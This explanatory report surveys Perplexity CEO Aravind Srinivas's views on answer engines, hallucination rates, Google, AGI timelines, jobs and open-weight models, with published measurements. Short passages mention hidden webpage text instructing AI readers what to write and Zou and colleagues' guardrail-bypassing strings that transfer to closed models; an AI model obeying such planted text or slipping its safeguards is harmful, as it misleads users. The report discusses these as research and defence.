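# Aravind Srinivas's public views on AI progress, open models and AI risk

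## Who is Aravind Srinivas, and why does he think cited answers can rival Google?

Aravind Srinivas is the co-founder and chief executive of Perplexity, whose product answers questions by searching the web and citing what it finds. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley and worked as an AI researcher at DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. In 2022, after about a year at OpenAI, he left to start a company. By his account, the commercial success of GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code, and of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E convinced him that AI was "no longer a researcher's world". He admired Larry Page more than any other founder. Page had also been a doctoral student and had turned an academic idea into Google. Perplexity released its first public search product on 7 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT appeared.

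Srinivas explains most of his reasoning in three long interviews. Nathan Labenz interviewed him twice in 2023 for The Cognitive Revolution, in *In Search of Truth w/ Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity AI* early in the year and *Gunning for Google with Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas* in the autumn. The third is the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*, from June 2024. Both hosts used Perplexity and praised it on air, so the interviews are better evidence of what Srinivas thinks than of whether he is right.

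### How an answer engine works

Perplexity depends on a large language model, a system that can write and answer questions because it has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can also hallucinate, which means it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. Srinivas traces his product to an early experience with this problem. When Perplexity's first employee asked for health insurance, Srinivas did not know what a deductible was. He told Fridman that Google had no incentive to give him a clear answer, because insurers were bidding for his attention. The team's own chatbot, which passed questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, answered directly but got things wrong. He and a co-founder then turned to the rule from academic writing that every sentence needs a source and anything without one is opinion.

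Srinivas calls the resulting product an answer engine. Before anyone asks a question, a program called a crawler visits web pages and collects their contents, and other software extracts the useful text and stores it in an index. When a question comes in, the engine ranks the stored pages, partly by matching words. A method named BM25 gives a page credit for containing the question's words, and more credit for rare words than for common ones. Srinivas says BM25 still beats most newer techniques, which turn texts into lists of numbers and compare their meanings. Perplexity combines the two approaches and also takes into account a site's authority and a page's age.

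The engine then picks the relevant paragraphs, or snippets, from the best pages and passes them to the language model with the question and an instruction to write a concise answer with a footnote for each sentence. Perplexity can use closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic or its own adaptation of Meta's open Llama 3. The ranking need not be perfect, because the model reads everything it receives and can base its answer on the right page even if that page ranks ninth or tenth. A person scanning Google's links gets annoyed if the right one is not among the first three or four.

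Grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, means tying a model's answer to documents retrieved for that question. Ordinary retrieval leaves the model free to add things from memory. Srinivas describes a stricter version, in which Perplexity tells its model to use only the retrieved text and to say it cannot give a good answer if that text is insufficient. But a model can fail to follow these instructions, and Srinivas conceded to Fridman that the method is not foolproof.

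### Where errors still get in

He listed four ways a hallucination can still occur. The question "Who is the Pope?", asked in late May 2025, can illustrate all four. Francis had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Journalists put this question to several AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.

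The model may be too weak, so that it still names Francis after receiving his obituary and a report on his successor. Microsoft's Copilot came close to this when it named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Alternatively, the engine may find the right page but have only a copy from March in its index, or extract a snippet that leaves out the relevant sentence. Srinivas's remedies for these snippet problems are a fresher index and more detailed snippets.

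Too much text is also a problem. If the engine gives the model whole pages on the history of the papacy, the model may miss Leo's name among all the material about other popes. Lastly, the search may return irrelevant pages. One of the links ChatGPT gave to support its wrong answer about Francis was to the Wikipedia article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. Srinivas thinks a skilful model should answer in such cases that it lacks the information.

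These remedies conflict, because adding detail to a thin snippet can bury the answer. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) offers recent evidence of this danger. In its tests of research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, deeper searching consistently lowered factual accuracy while surface measures of citation quality held steady. A reader would therefore see no sign in the links that the report had become less accurate.

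His list also omits pages that are current and on topic but false. A model that follows such a page faithfully will repeat the falsehood with a correct citation. Perplexity did something similar when Radio France asked it why people hate Tesla. It drew on a satirical column without indicating that the column was satire. Srinivas does recognise deliberate manipulation. He told Fridman that a website can contain invisible text telling any AI that reads it what to write, and he called the defence a "cat and mouse" affair in which some fixes must come after the attack.

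Srinivas's strict rule is supposed to keep the model's own memory out of its answers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) broke the answers of several search-equipped assistants into single claims and checked each against the retrieved pages. The answers mixed cited evidence, search results the assistant had used without citing, and things the model had learned in training. Claims with no support in the pages scored poorly on factuality, which is a point in favour of Srinivas's rule, if a company can get its model to follow it.

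### Have the errors fallen?

In June 2024 Srinivas predicted that hallucinations would "drop exponentially" as models improved and Perplexity's index became fresher and more detailed. He expected a long tail of failures to remain, but thought users would find them harder and harder to reach. Taken literally, an exponential drop means that the error rate keeps halving over equal periods, for example from 40% to 20% to 10%. Checking this requires measuring the same product repeatedly by the same method, which few outside groups have done.

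It also matters which error they count. An assistant can give a wrong answer, or it can give a right answer but cite a page that does not support it. In the second case, the reader is correctly informed but cannot use the citation to check the answer, which is its purpose.

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from March 2025, mostly tests whether AI search tools can find and name a source. Researchers at Columbia University took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked eight tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries, 200 per tool. Perplexity got 37% wrong, compared with more than 60% for the eight tools together. The paid version, Perplexity Pro, gave more right answers and more wrong ones than the free version, mainly because it declined to answer less often. That is awkward for Perplexity,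 whose founding rule is that the model should admit when it lacks evidence.

The test is limited evidence because the researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results, which guaranteed Google a perfect score. They also ran each query only once, on a task that few people would give an assistant. Srinivas also told Fridman that crawlers have to respect the file in which a website lists what they may not visit. National Geographic blocks Perplexity's crawler, yet in the test Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from the magazine's paywalled articles. The Tow Center acknowledges that Perplexity may have found the material elsewhere.

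The EBU and BBC study comes closer to everyday use. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, which is important because broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their work. Of Perplexity's 681 answers, 30% had at least one significant problem, the lowest share of the four.

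The EBU figures also separate inaccuracy from poor sourcing. Journalists judged 111 of Perplexity's answers (16%) inaccurate enough to mislead a reader, and found significant sourcing faults in 101 (15%). One inaccurate answer was that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law does not regulate it at all. In a case of poor sourcing, Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but cited a page that contained no such description. In another, it found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the broadcaster he had not. Under Srinivas's rule, the model should have answered "not enough information".

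The BBC's comparison with its own December 2024 test is the most useful part for judging the forecast. Over those six months, Perplexity's rate of significant sourcing faults fell to somewhere between 10% and 15%. Its accuracy did not improve, and all four assistants ended with significant inaccuracies in 20–29% of answers. The comparison is rough because the BBC tested the paid version of Perplexity in December and the free one in spring, and the second round had only 237 answers across all four assistants. It would probably still have shown an error rate that halved every couple of months, but it could have missed a slower decline.

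For *DeepTRACE* (2025), Venkit, Zhou and colleagues ran 303 questions through nine search tools and research agents in August 2025. They split the answers into statements and had a language model judge whether each listed page supported each statement. Perplexity's deep research mode scored 58% on citation accuracy, the share of citations whose page supports the sentence citing it, and 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed page.

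The 97.5% figure for unsupported statements may be unreliable, because the language model that judged them agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks). It is also hard to reconcile with the 58% citation accuracy. An average Perplexity report contained about 30 statements and six citations, so at 58% accuracy, three or four citations per report led to real support. Both figures can be right only if nearly all of those citations belonged to statements that the judge had set aside as irrelevant, although averaging percentages across reports may explain part of the gap. The 58% is easier to believe, and it is still poor. OpenAI's GPT-5 research agent did far better in the same audit, with 79% citation accuracy and 12.5% of statements unsupported, so the technique doesn't have to produce poorly grounded reports.

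The worst trend for Srinivas comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while their rate of declining to answer fell from 31% to zero. Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero to 46%, as Euronews (2025) reported. Some of NewsGuard's prompts are leading questions or imitate a malicious user, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explained, so 46% is not the error rate for normal questions, but the increase is still hard to dismiss. NewsGuard attributes the general rise to chatbots that gained web search and stopped refusing to answer, but Perplexity had already been searching the web since 2022. NewsGuard gave no reason for Perplexity's decline beyond noting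 user complaints.

Results from 2026 are better for the field but provide little evidence about Perplexity itself. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the January false-claim rate at just over 28% for eleven chatbots, including Perplexity. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six other chatbots with 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the best three got about 94–96% right, but the questions were multiple choice and performance dropped sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Long research reports remain harder. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test on 100 tasks taken from real Perplexity usage, in which the best system scored 68% on factual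 accuracy and 65% on citation quality.

Srinivas was right that answers would improve, at least for the best systems on clear questions. In measurements of Perplexity's own product through 2025, sourcing improved in one comparison while accuracy stayed flat, and performance on false news claims got much worse. None of these results looks like an exponential decline in errors.

### What Google would rather not do

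Srinivas's argument about Google assumes that the answers are good enough, and the rest of it is about money. When Fridman asked whether Perplexity could beat Google, Srinivas replied that it did not have to. Google had spent about 20 years perfecting its page of links, he argued, and a startup could not compete by making a slightly better one. It could compete by replacing the links with a written answer, which Google did not want to do.

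He gave two reasons for Google's reluctance. The first was the cost of computing. On The Cognitive Revolution in early 2023, he estimated that running a language model on each of Google's billions of daily queries would cost billions of dollars a year. Perplexity could afford it because it had far fewer queries. The second reason was advertising. Companies bid for a high place among the links for a given search and pay when someone clicks, and a direct answer removes much of the reason to click. Srinivas compared this with Amazon's early move into cloud computing. Renting out servers was attractive to a retailer with thin or negative margins, but for Google it was less profitable than search advertising.

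Perplexity's alternative was to charge its users. A subscriber who gets poor answers can cancel, so the company earns more by serving readers well. But in 2024 Srinivas did not rule out advertising. He told Fridman that subscriptions made Perplexity less "desperate" for it, and he pointed to Netflix's mix of subscriptions and advertisements as perhaps the best model. Any advertisements would have to preserve users' trust in the answers. Perplexity has since run trials of advertising.

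The cost argument had a weakness from the start, because the dramatically cheaper language models Srinivas was betting on would help Google as much as Perplexity. By 2025 Google was placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links for some searches. The EBU found that these summaries often did not appear for questions about current news, but it also cited a survey in which more than half of people had seen an AI-generated search response. Google was evidently willing to risk losing some clicks. The advertising argument may still explain why it used the summaries selectively. Srinivas never claimed that Google was in danger, and he pointed out that its cloud business and YouTube were together bringing in about $100 billion a year.

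Written answers also create a problem for both Perplexity and Google. They need publishers to keep producing the pages they summarise, but many publishers depend on visits from search. The Financial Times reported a 25–30% fall in readers arriving from search. Perplexity's response includes a programme that shares revenue with participating publishers.

Perplexity also depended on Google, the company it was challenging. Its first version took the top few Google results and had GPT-3.5 summarise them in about three sentences. In early 2023 Srinivas hoped that Google and Microsoft would not cut off access to their indexes. By the autumn, when he returned to The Cognitive Revolution, Perplexity was building its own. He said the web has about a trillion pages, but an index needs only the best ones, perhaps one billion or ten billion, and a company that captured those would be hard to copy. He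 hoped to rank them partly by how often answers cite a site, much as Google had first ranked pages by how many others linked to them.

Perplexity also changed course on browsers. In 2023 Srinivas was still explaining why the company had not built one, but in 2025 it released Comet and bid for Google's Chrome. A browser determines where a query goes before any search engine can compete on the quality of its answer, so a company that wants people to change their habits has good reason to own one. But the bid for Chrome is hard to reconcile with the claim a year earlier that Perplexity had no need to take Google on.

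## How soon does he expect artificial general intelligence, and what would count as a sign of it?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Srinivas uses the term in several senses, and the only time he is known to have attached a number of years to it, he was talking about a weak version. In early 2023 Labenz asked him on The Cognitive Revolution about a question on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts. The question asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. A single system has to do all of the following:

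- pass the Turing test, by conversing so well that people take it for a human;
- get 90% of Winograd challenges right, which means working out what a pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

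Labenz thought AI had met the first three or soon would, and that the game was the furthest from being solved. The forecasters' median estimate was about five years away. Srinivas leaned towards a shorter time, "maybe two to three years".

He knew the difficulty with the game from his own research, which included work on Decision Transformer, a method that trains a neural network to continue a record of past situations, actions and rewards in a way that earns more reward. Montezuma's Revenge gives rewards so rarely that a system learning by trial and error has almost nothing to learn from. Without that problem, Srinivas said, one or two years would be enough. He suggested using language to guide the exploration, which he believed nobody had tried. The idea is plausible, since a model trained on text about what keys and ladders are for can use that information to guess where to go next.

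His estimate of "two to three" years proved too short, since that period had ended by early 2026 and the question was still open on Metaculus that year. The median forecast there was 3 September 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters, and the middle half of their estimates ran from September 2026 to November 2029. An earlier version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median of October 2026, so the expected date slipped by almost a year while AI was improving quickly. September 2027 is about four and a half years after the interview, so his "under five" may still turn out right.

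The evidence supports Srinivas better on exploration. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts a system into unfamiliar games without written instructions, so it has to discover the goal by exploring. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The gap fits his hunch that reasoning in language would help a system explore, but it doesn't settle the Metaculus question, which is about a particular game played in real time.

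### Counting work instead of passing tests

After answering the question, Srinivas called its criteria "pretty arbitrary" and said a weak AGI "sort of already exists", because someone could plug existing systems together and meet most of the list. He thought people who focused on the Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge were missing language models' effect on the economy. Companies were already using the models for marketing, sales, programming and data labelling, which he said "is AGI in some sense to me". He cited OpenAI's definition, which he summarised as all remote work that has economic value. He said DeepMind thought about AGI like academics and OpenAI like economists, and he sided with OpenAI.

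Work is a more useful measure than an Atari game, but he applied it loosely, because doing some valuable work is far from doing all remote work. If AGI only has to do some valuable work, it had arrived before the interview began and there was nothing left to forecast. AGI that can do all remote work has still not arrived, since GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, in AGI Society's listed results.

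Srinivas gave the example of a firm that would once have hired ten programmers and now hires three. If three people produce what ten did, each produces about 3.3 times as much, so programming employment rises only if customers want more than 3.3 times as much software once it is cheaper. Srinivas did not discuss this. He reasoned mostly from his own company, Perplexity, which had seven or eight people and no marketing staff. Its engineers wrote its iPhone app by asking Perplexity about Apple's documentation.

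He wanted AGI "so that humans can just go back to living", with every day like a weekend. He argued that people would live like millionaires, much as anyone who buys an iPhone already has the same phone as Elon Musk. The comparison works for goods that become cheap, but not for the rent of someone who has lost their income. Srinivas saw this problem, and when Labenz asked for his fears, he named income inequality, "at least in the short term". Companies would need only the best engineers, and others would have to keep finding new ways to be useful until nobody was, at which point there could be a basic income for everyone. He did not say how a country would get from that inequality to a basic income.

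### What he has said about jobs since

Srinivas has consistently forecast short-term losses followed by long-term gains, though his emphasis has shifted. *AI Shakeup, Layoffs & India's Billion-Dollar Bet* (Brown, 2025) quotes him from March 2025 calling "a lot of labor displacement" the dystopian part of AI. In July he was more specific, saying on The Verge's Decoder podcast that a week of a recruiter's work, finding candidates and contacting them, "is just one prompt", as Gizmodo reported. According to Storyboard18, he expected Comet, Perplexity's browser, to take over the work of recruiters and executive assistants once it had a stronger reasoning model, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5. Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO predicts AI could replace recruiters and assistants* reported a timeline of "as little as 6 months" and noted his admission that Comet still struggled with long tasks.

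Both models were out by the autumn. In November he told an audience at the University of Chicago that an assistant able to book travel and schedule doctor's appointments "sounds magical" but would need someone to fix a thousand bugs first, according to the Polsky Center's *Fireside Chat with Perplexity AI’s Aravind Srinivas*. That doesn't sound as if he expected to replace executive assistants within two months. Still, being some months off would be normal for someone in his position. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found the leaders of AI companies only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. If his forecast about recruiters follows that pattern, it could take until January 2027 to come true.

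He gave a more careful view in a September 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said a financial adviser who only picks stocks will not be smarter than Perplexity, but one who can get a client into a private equity fund may still be worth paying. Likewise, an estate agent is useful for finding houses that are not on the market, but not for forwarding public listings. This is better than his analysis of recruiters because it separates the tasks within a job. But the tasks he expects to disappear are often those that beginners do. When his host raised this, he answered that people "need to push further", which is hard advice for someone who has yet to get a first job.

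By March 2026 he sounded much more cheerful. "The reality is most people don't enjoy their jobs," he said on the All-In podcast, and AI would let them start their own small businesses (Fortune, 2026). Srinivas sells the tools he was recommending. He presented "temporary job displacement" as something to accept for a "glorious future". The remark drew criticism online, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Faces Backlash Over ‘Glorious Future’ Remark on AI Job Losses* attributed to a widening gap between such optimism and people's economic situation. The longer quotation in the Miami Herald includes a condition that the new business must cover its owner's needs for a year or more. His argument depends on that condition, because many people who dislike their work do it for the wages, but he gave no estimate of how many could meet it.

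### More computing power for each answer

When Fridman asked him for a timeline in June 2024, Srinivas no longer offered a number. He did not expect "one single moment" at which AI was transformed, though he said he might be wrong. He expected progress to depend on a few clever breakthroughs in the use of inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer rather than during training.

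On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Srinivas said "real reasoning breakthroughs" would begin when more inference compute produced dramatically better answers. He described an AI that at first doesn't know the answer to a hard question, then does a great deal of research and returns a week later with an answer that astonishes the person who asked. As an example, he imagined a researcher in 2016 asking how to get a model 100 times better from the same computing power, and receiving the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. He valued that answer at about a trillion dollars and thought a buyer could reasonably pay $100 million for it, which raised the question of who could afford to ask.

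He also described STaR, a method by which a model might learn to reason. Developers give the model questions whose answers they know, and it writes an explanation that leads to an answer. If the answer is right, they train the model on that explanation. If it is wrong, they show the model the right answer, ask what reasoning would have led there, and train it on that reasoning. Then they move on to harder questions. Srinivas thought repeating this process might raise a model's score on a mathematics test from 30% to 75 or 80%. He was betting that the skill would carry over to other tasks and make agents possible, but said nobody had shown this yet.

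Soon afterward, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer and do better with more time. Todd counts inference compute among four drivers of progress that have all kept working, along with training on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning, and the software that turns a model into an agent. Srinivas's forecast about inference was his best technical one, but he also expected training to matter less once inference was solved, and training has continued to drive progress.

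He also seems to have been right that there would be no single moment when AGI arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test. If people in the industry cannot agree on whether AGI has arrived, there was no moment of the sort Fridman asked about.

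### Where would the new signal come from?

Fridman wondered whether AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion by talking to and learning from one another. Srinivas would not rule it out, but he said a system needs some signal of which attempts were good, and it is hard to see how two copies of a model can create that signal from nothing.

Programs have become superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves, with the rules determining who won. In mathematics and programming, software can provide similar feedback by checking a proof or running a program. But if a model predicts the stock market for the next quarter, nobody can yet tell whether it is right. Srinivas saw partial solutions. Developers could hide the most recent quarter from a model and score its prediction against what had happened, or let agents carry out tasks in a closed-off browser while people check the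 results. Each solution requires building a new collection of tasks. He also thought a million copies of the same brilliant researcher might become an echo chamber unless someone gave them different views of the world, and he didn't know how to do that without writing the differences in by hand.

He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one. He said that if anyone found a way to keep making a system more capable by repeating the same computation, they could buy a million chips and scale it up, with a few people pressing yes and no buttons along the way. He would expect an intelligence explosion at that point. "It doesn't seem like we are anywhere close to this," he said, though he allowed that a lab might be doing it in secret. He was describing mid-2024 and did not predict how long this would stay true.

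The argument about signal has held up better than his doubts about how far self-improvement could go. It implies that AI will advance fastest where answers can be checked, and the major AI discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics and the theory of algorithms.

### An idea worthy of a doctoral student

Srinivas told Fridman that the right point to estimate a timeline would be when AI showed its first sign of creating new knowledge. His standard was a doctoral student, though not one of the greatest, whose paper had real impact. "Today's systems don't seem capable of doing anything of this nature," he said. He thought AI would probably get there at some point, since nothing made it impossible in principle.

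Mathematicians and computer scientists have since seen several such signs. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. In September OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI said that another internal model had generated the proof and that GPT-6 Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society noted that month that the proof was still open to independent scrutiny. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

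The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the work themselves, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in his November 2026 blog post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen".

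These results easily pass the test of a doctoral student's new idea. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture also comes close to something else Srinivas wanted, an AI that questions accepted ideas, as Galileo did, and is right. But he wanted answers to "real practical questions" that people understand poorly. His examples were where Covid came from, how to treat Parkinson's disease and whether the weight-loss drug Ozempic has side effects. He told Fridman he was "not talking about" an AI that had to solve the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

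Using this remark to dismiss the proofs would be unfair, because Srinivas set the bar lower than the prize problems and AI cleared the higher bar. But the Covid question differs from a proof in more than difficulty. A proof is either valid or not, while the evidence about Covid conflicts and may be incomplete, and more reasoning can't supply records that nobody kept. AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it could settle such a question, for the reasons in his own argument about signal.

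The spanning tree algorithm comes closest to what he wanted. He admired insights that were practical and simple at heart, and named as examples Google's PageRank and the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies. Connecting a network cheaply is a practical problem, but it is less clear whether the new algorithm will change practice, because existing methods were already very nearly as fast.

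### Who chose the questions?

People had posed all four of these problems and worked on them for decades or longer, which is relevant to Srinivas's most repeated claim, that curiosity will remain human. Even if AI learned to reason like the physicist Richard Feynman, he told Fridman, "it's us still asking them to go explore something". He saw no indication that anyone could imitate Feynman's curiosity about so many things.

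He knew of a possible counterexample from Berkeley, where Alyosha Efros had worked on agents that received no reward and went wherever their predictions turned out wrong. One such agent could finish a level of a Mario game. Srinivas argued that the game's designers had made new things keep appearing ahead of the player, so curiosity happened to lead to the exit. The same objection applies to GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, because although the model had to find out what each game's goal was, a person had put that goal in the game.

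Fridman noted that Perplexity suggests further questions after each answer, and asked whether an AI couldn't follow such a chain by itself. Srinivas answered that the user makes the first decision and remains free to ask something else. He has kept to this position, saying in the Polsky Center talk that "Curiosity is uniquely human." In an email interview published the same month, *We will always have a question AI can't answer* (Mattoo, 2025), he called the search for wisdom "eternal". In January 2026 he said that no AI system had yet asked a foundational question purely out of curiosity, according to Storyboard18's *AI can solve problems but humans decide what matters, says Perplexity CEO* (2026).

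The claim covers both whether AI can come up with questions worth asking and whether it asks them out of interest. Mathematicians could test the first by having a model propose conjectures and judging them without knowing their source, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle the second. The discoveries of 2026 don't settle the first either. Companies that want to show what their models can do have good reason to choose famous open problems, because everyone will recognise the solution. The fact that people chose the problems therefore doesn't show what the models could have found on their own. The claim also suits Perplexity, which exists to serve human curiosity, because it implies that people must still supply the curiosity themselves.

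### No newer date

Srinivas does not appear to have given a newer date for AGI. When the Chicago audience wanted predictions, he said he had only one, "accuracy". He had told Fridman that an estimate would be possible once AI produced its first new idea. AI had done so by May 2026 at the latest, but 20VC's *Aravind Srinivas* (2026) lists no year for AGI among the topics of his interview that June, which include AI that designs chips, discovers drugs and cures diseases.

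The list gives "The Model Is NOT The Product" as the most important insight in AI. He has expressed similar views since at least early 2023, when he said users didn't care which model Perplexity ran as long as the answer was good. In September 2025 he called it "almost impossible" for a new company to build competitive models, because it would have to keep paying for the next model. If the value lies in agents that finish a task, the date a model passes a test for general intelligence matters less to him than whether the agent can be trusted with the work. This view is also convenient for Perplexity, which depends heavily on other firms' models.

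His bet on inference has led him to focus on electricity, since a system that reasons for a week uses power the whole time. According to the 20VC list, he calls power the biggest bottleneck in AI for the next decade. In January he had suggested avoiding it with chips efficient enough to run capable models on people's own devices, which would remove much of the need for large data centres.

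## Why does he favour open models, and does the argument hold?

A capable model can run on someone's own device only if that person has its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. When a company releases an open model, anyone can download, run and change its weights. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and everyone else can only send it requests. Srinivas usually calls open models "open source", though many companies that release weights don't release their training data.

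He made his fullest case for openness on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024. Fridman brought up Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had invested in Perplexity. LeCun's position, as Fridman put it, was that open source is the only way to keep AI safe. Srinivas agreed, and asked why anyone who thought something was dangerous wouldn't want "more eyeballs on it". Put in order, his argument goes like this:

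1. If a system is dangerous, more people should examine it.
2. Open weights let more people examine it, so they discover sooner how someone could misuse it.
3. Once people know about a kind of misuse, they can build guardrails against it.
4. Academics who have the weights may make discoveries that protect closed models too.
5. So dangerous AI is safer in the open.

Good evidence supports step 4. In 2023 a group led by Andy Zou at Carnegie Mellon University used open models to find strings of text that bypassed a model's guardrails, and many of those strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. The companies behind the closed models learned about a weakness they might have missed. But Srinivas overstated the point when he said "we wouldn't have discovered all this" without open models, because users had already found plenty of such tricks by typing prompts into ChatGPT.

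### Who else is looking

Fridman objected that some of the people examining open models would be malicious. He said those who fear AGI think it differs from earlier technologies because it could improve so fast that such people could do harm on a huge scale before anyone could respond. Srinivas replied that openness lets people find misuse faster and "build the right guardrails against it too". He was repeating steps 2 and 3, and didn't say what happens when the person who finds the weakness wants to use it. Fridman didn't press him, since he also thought openness was the best way forward, "at least at this time".

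The reply is stronger for ordinary open-source software than for open models. If someone finds a hole in a web server, its developers publish a fix, and the people who run the server install it because they want to be safe. Someone who wants to misuse an open model has no reason to install a safer version. They can keep the old copy, and the developer cannot recall it. A company that finds the same weakness in a closed model can change the model for every user at once, or close the accounts of people who abuse it.

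Openness can still help with defences outside the model. If researchers find that an open model is good at breaking into a certain kind of computer system, the owners of those systems can strengthen them. This takes time, so the argument depends on how much more capable each new model is than the last. Srinivas expected progress without a single transforming moment. If he is right, defenders get some practice on weaker models before stronger ones arrive. If a new open model were suddenly much more capable, attackers and defenders would start learning about it at the same time.

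Closed models don't completely shut out malicious people, either. Fridman was worried about the kind of use where an attacker combines automated hacking tools with a cheap open model, but an attacker could also buy access to a closed model from an illicit reseller. Keeping the weights private wouldn't prevent that, though the model's owner could cut off the account once it noticed.

Srinivas gave Fridman a more sweeping answer to worries about open models, saying that the whole conversation about weights being dangerous was "really flawed" and that what mattered was the application and who had access. He has a point about answers like the $100 million one he had imagined, which he was discussing at the time, since the weights are useless to someone who can't pay to run them for a week. But someone sending fraudulent emails or looking for badly protected computers needs far less computing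 power, and may find the free weights the most valuable part. He was right that withholding weights doesn't stop power from concentrating, but this doesn't make it safe to release them.

### What Perplexity gets out of it

Srinivas also wanted open models so that outsiders would have good base models and could try out ways of turning them into good reasoners. This reason had little to do with safety. A base model is what a developer has after the first and most expensive stage of training, on huge amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills.

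He was particularly interested in small models. Large ones memorise many facts while learning to reason, and he compared this to preparing for an exam without notes. Microsoft was trying to train small models only on text useful for reasoning, some of it written by GPT-4. If a small model could learn to reason and look up its facts, as in an open-book exam, developers would no longer need giant clusters of chips for training. He admitted it was hard to know which text such a model needed.

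Perplexity was already benefiting from open base models. It post-trained Meta's Llama 3 to summarise, cite references and handle longer texts, and called the result Sonar. Because Perplexity ran Sonar itself, it could make Sonar faster than the OpenAI and Anthropic models it also offered subscribers. Srinivas said Sonar still lagged behind GPT-4o on questions that needed more reasoning.

In autumn 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that Perplexity had "no other option" but to train its own models and make them good. By June 2024, when Fridman asked whether he hoped Sonar would become the product's main model, he said "We don't care", though he added that Perplexity would still work towards it. The two statements are easier to reconcile because Llama allowed Perplexity to have its own model without paying for the most expensive stage of training, and to keep buying from OpenAI and Anthropic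 where their models were better.

That choice is worth a lot of money. Srinivas described having to decide whether to spend another $10–20 million on chips or pay a model provider another $5–10 million. A supplier has less power to raise its prices if the customer can switch to a free model. He also said in 2023 that once language models became a commodity with open weights, whoever had the best data would have the advantage. Perplexity was building an index of the web's best pages, so open models would reduce what it pays for models and make that index more valuable.

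None of this makes the safety argument wrong, and he was frank about part of it. He told Fridman that as the head of a startup he was "very grateful" to Meta and Mark Zuckerberg for releasing Llama, which he thought was close to GPT-4. He hoped it would lead to more players instead of "two or three companies controlling the most capable models". But the policy he was defending saves his company money, so his reasons for it should count for more than his confidence in it.

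### Taking the censorship out of DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Srinivas was impressed, and wrote on X that DeepSeek had largely replicated o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and open-sourced it.

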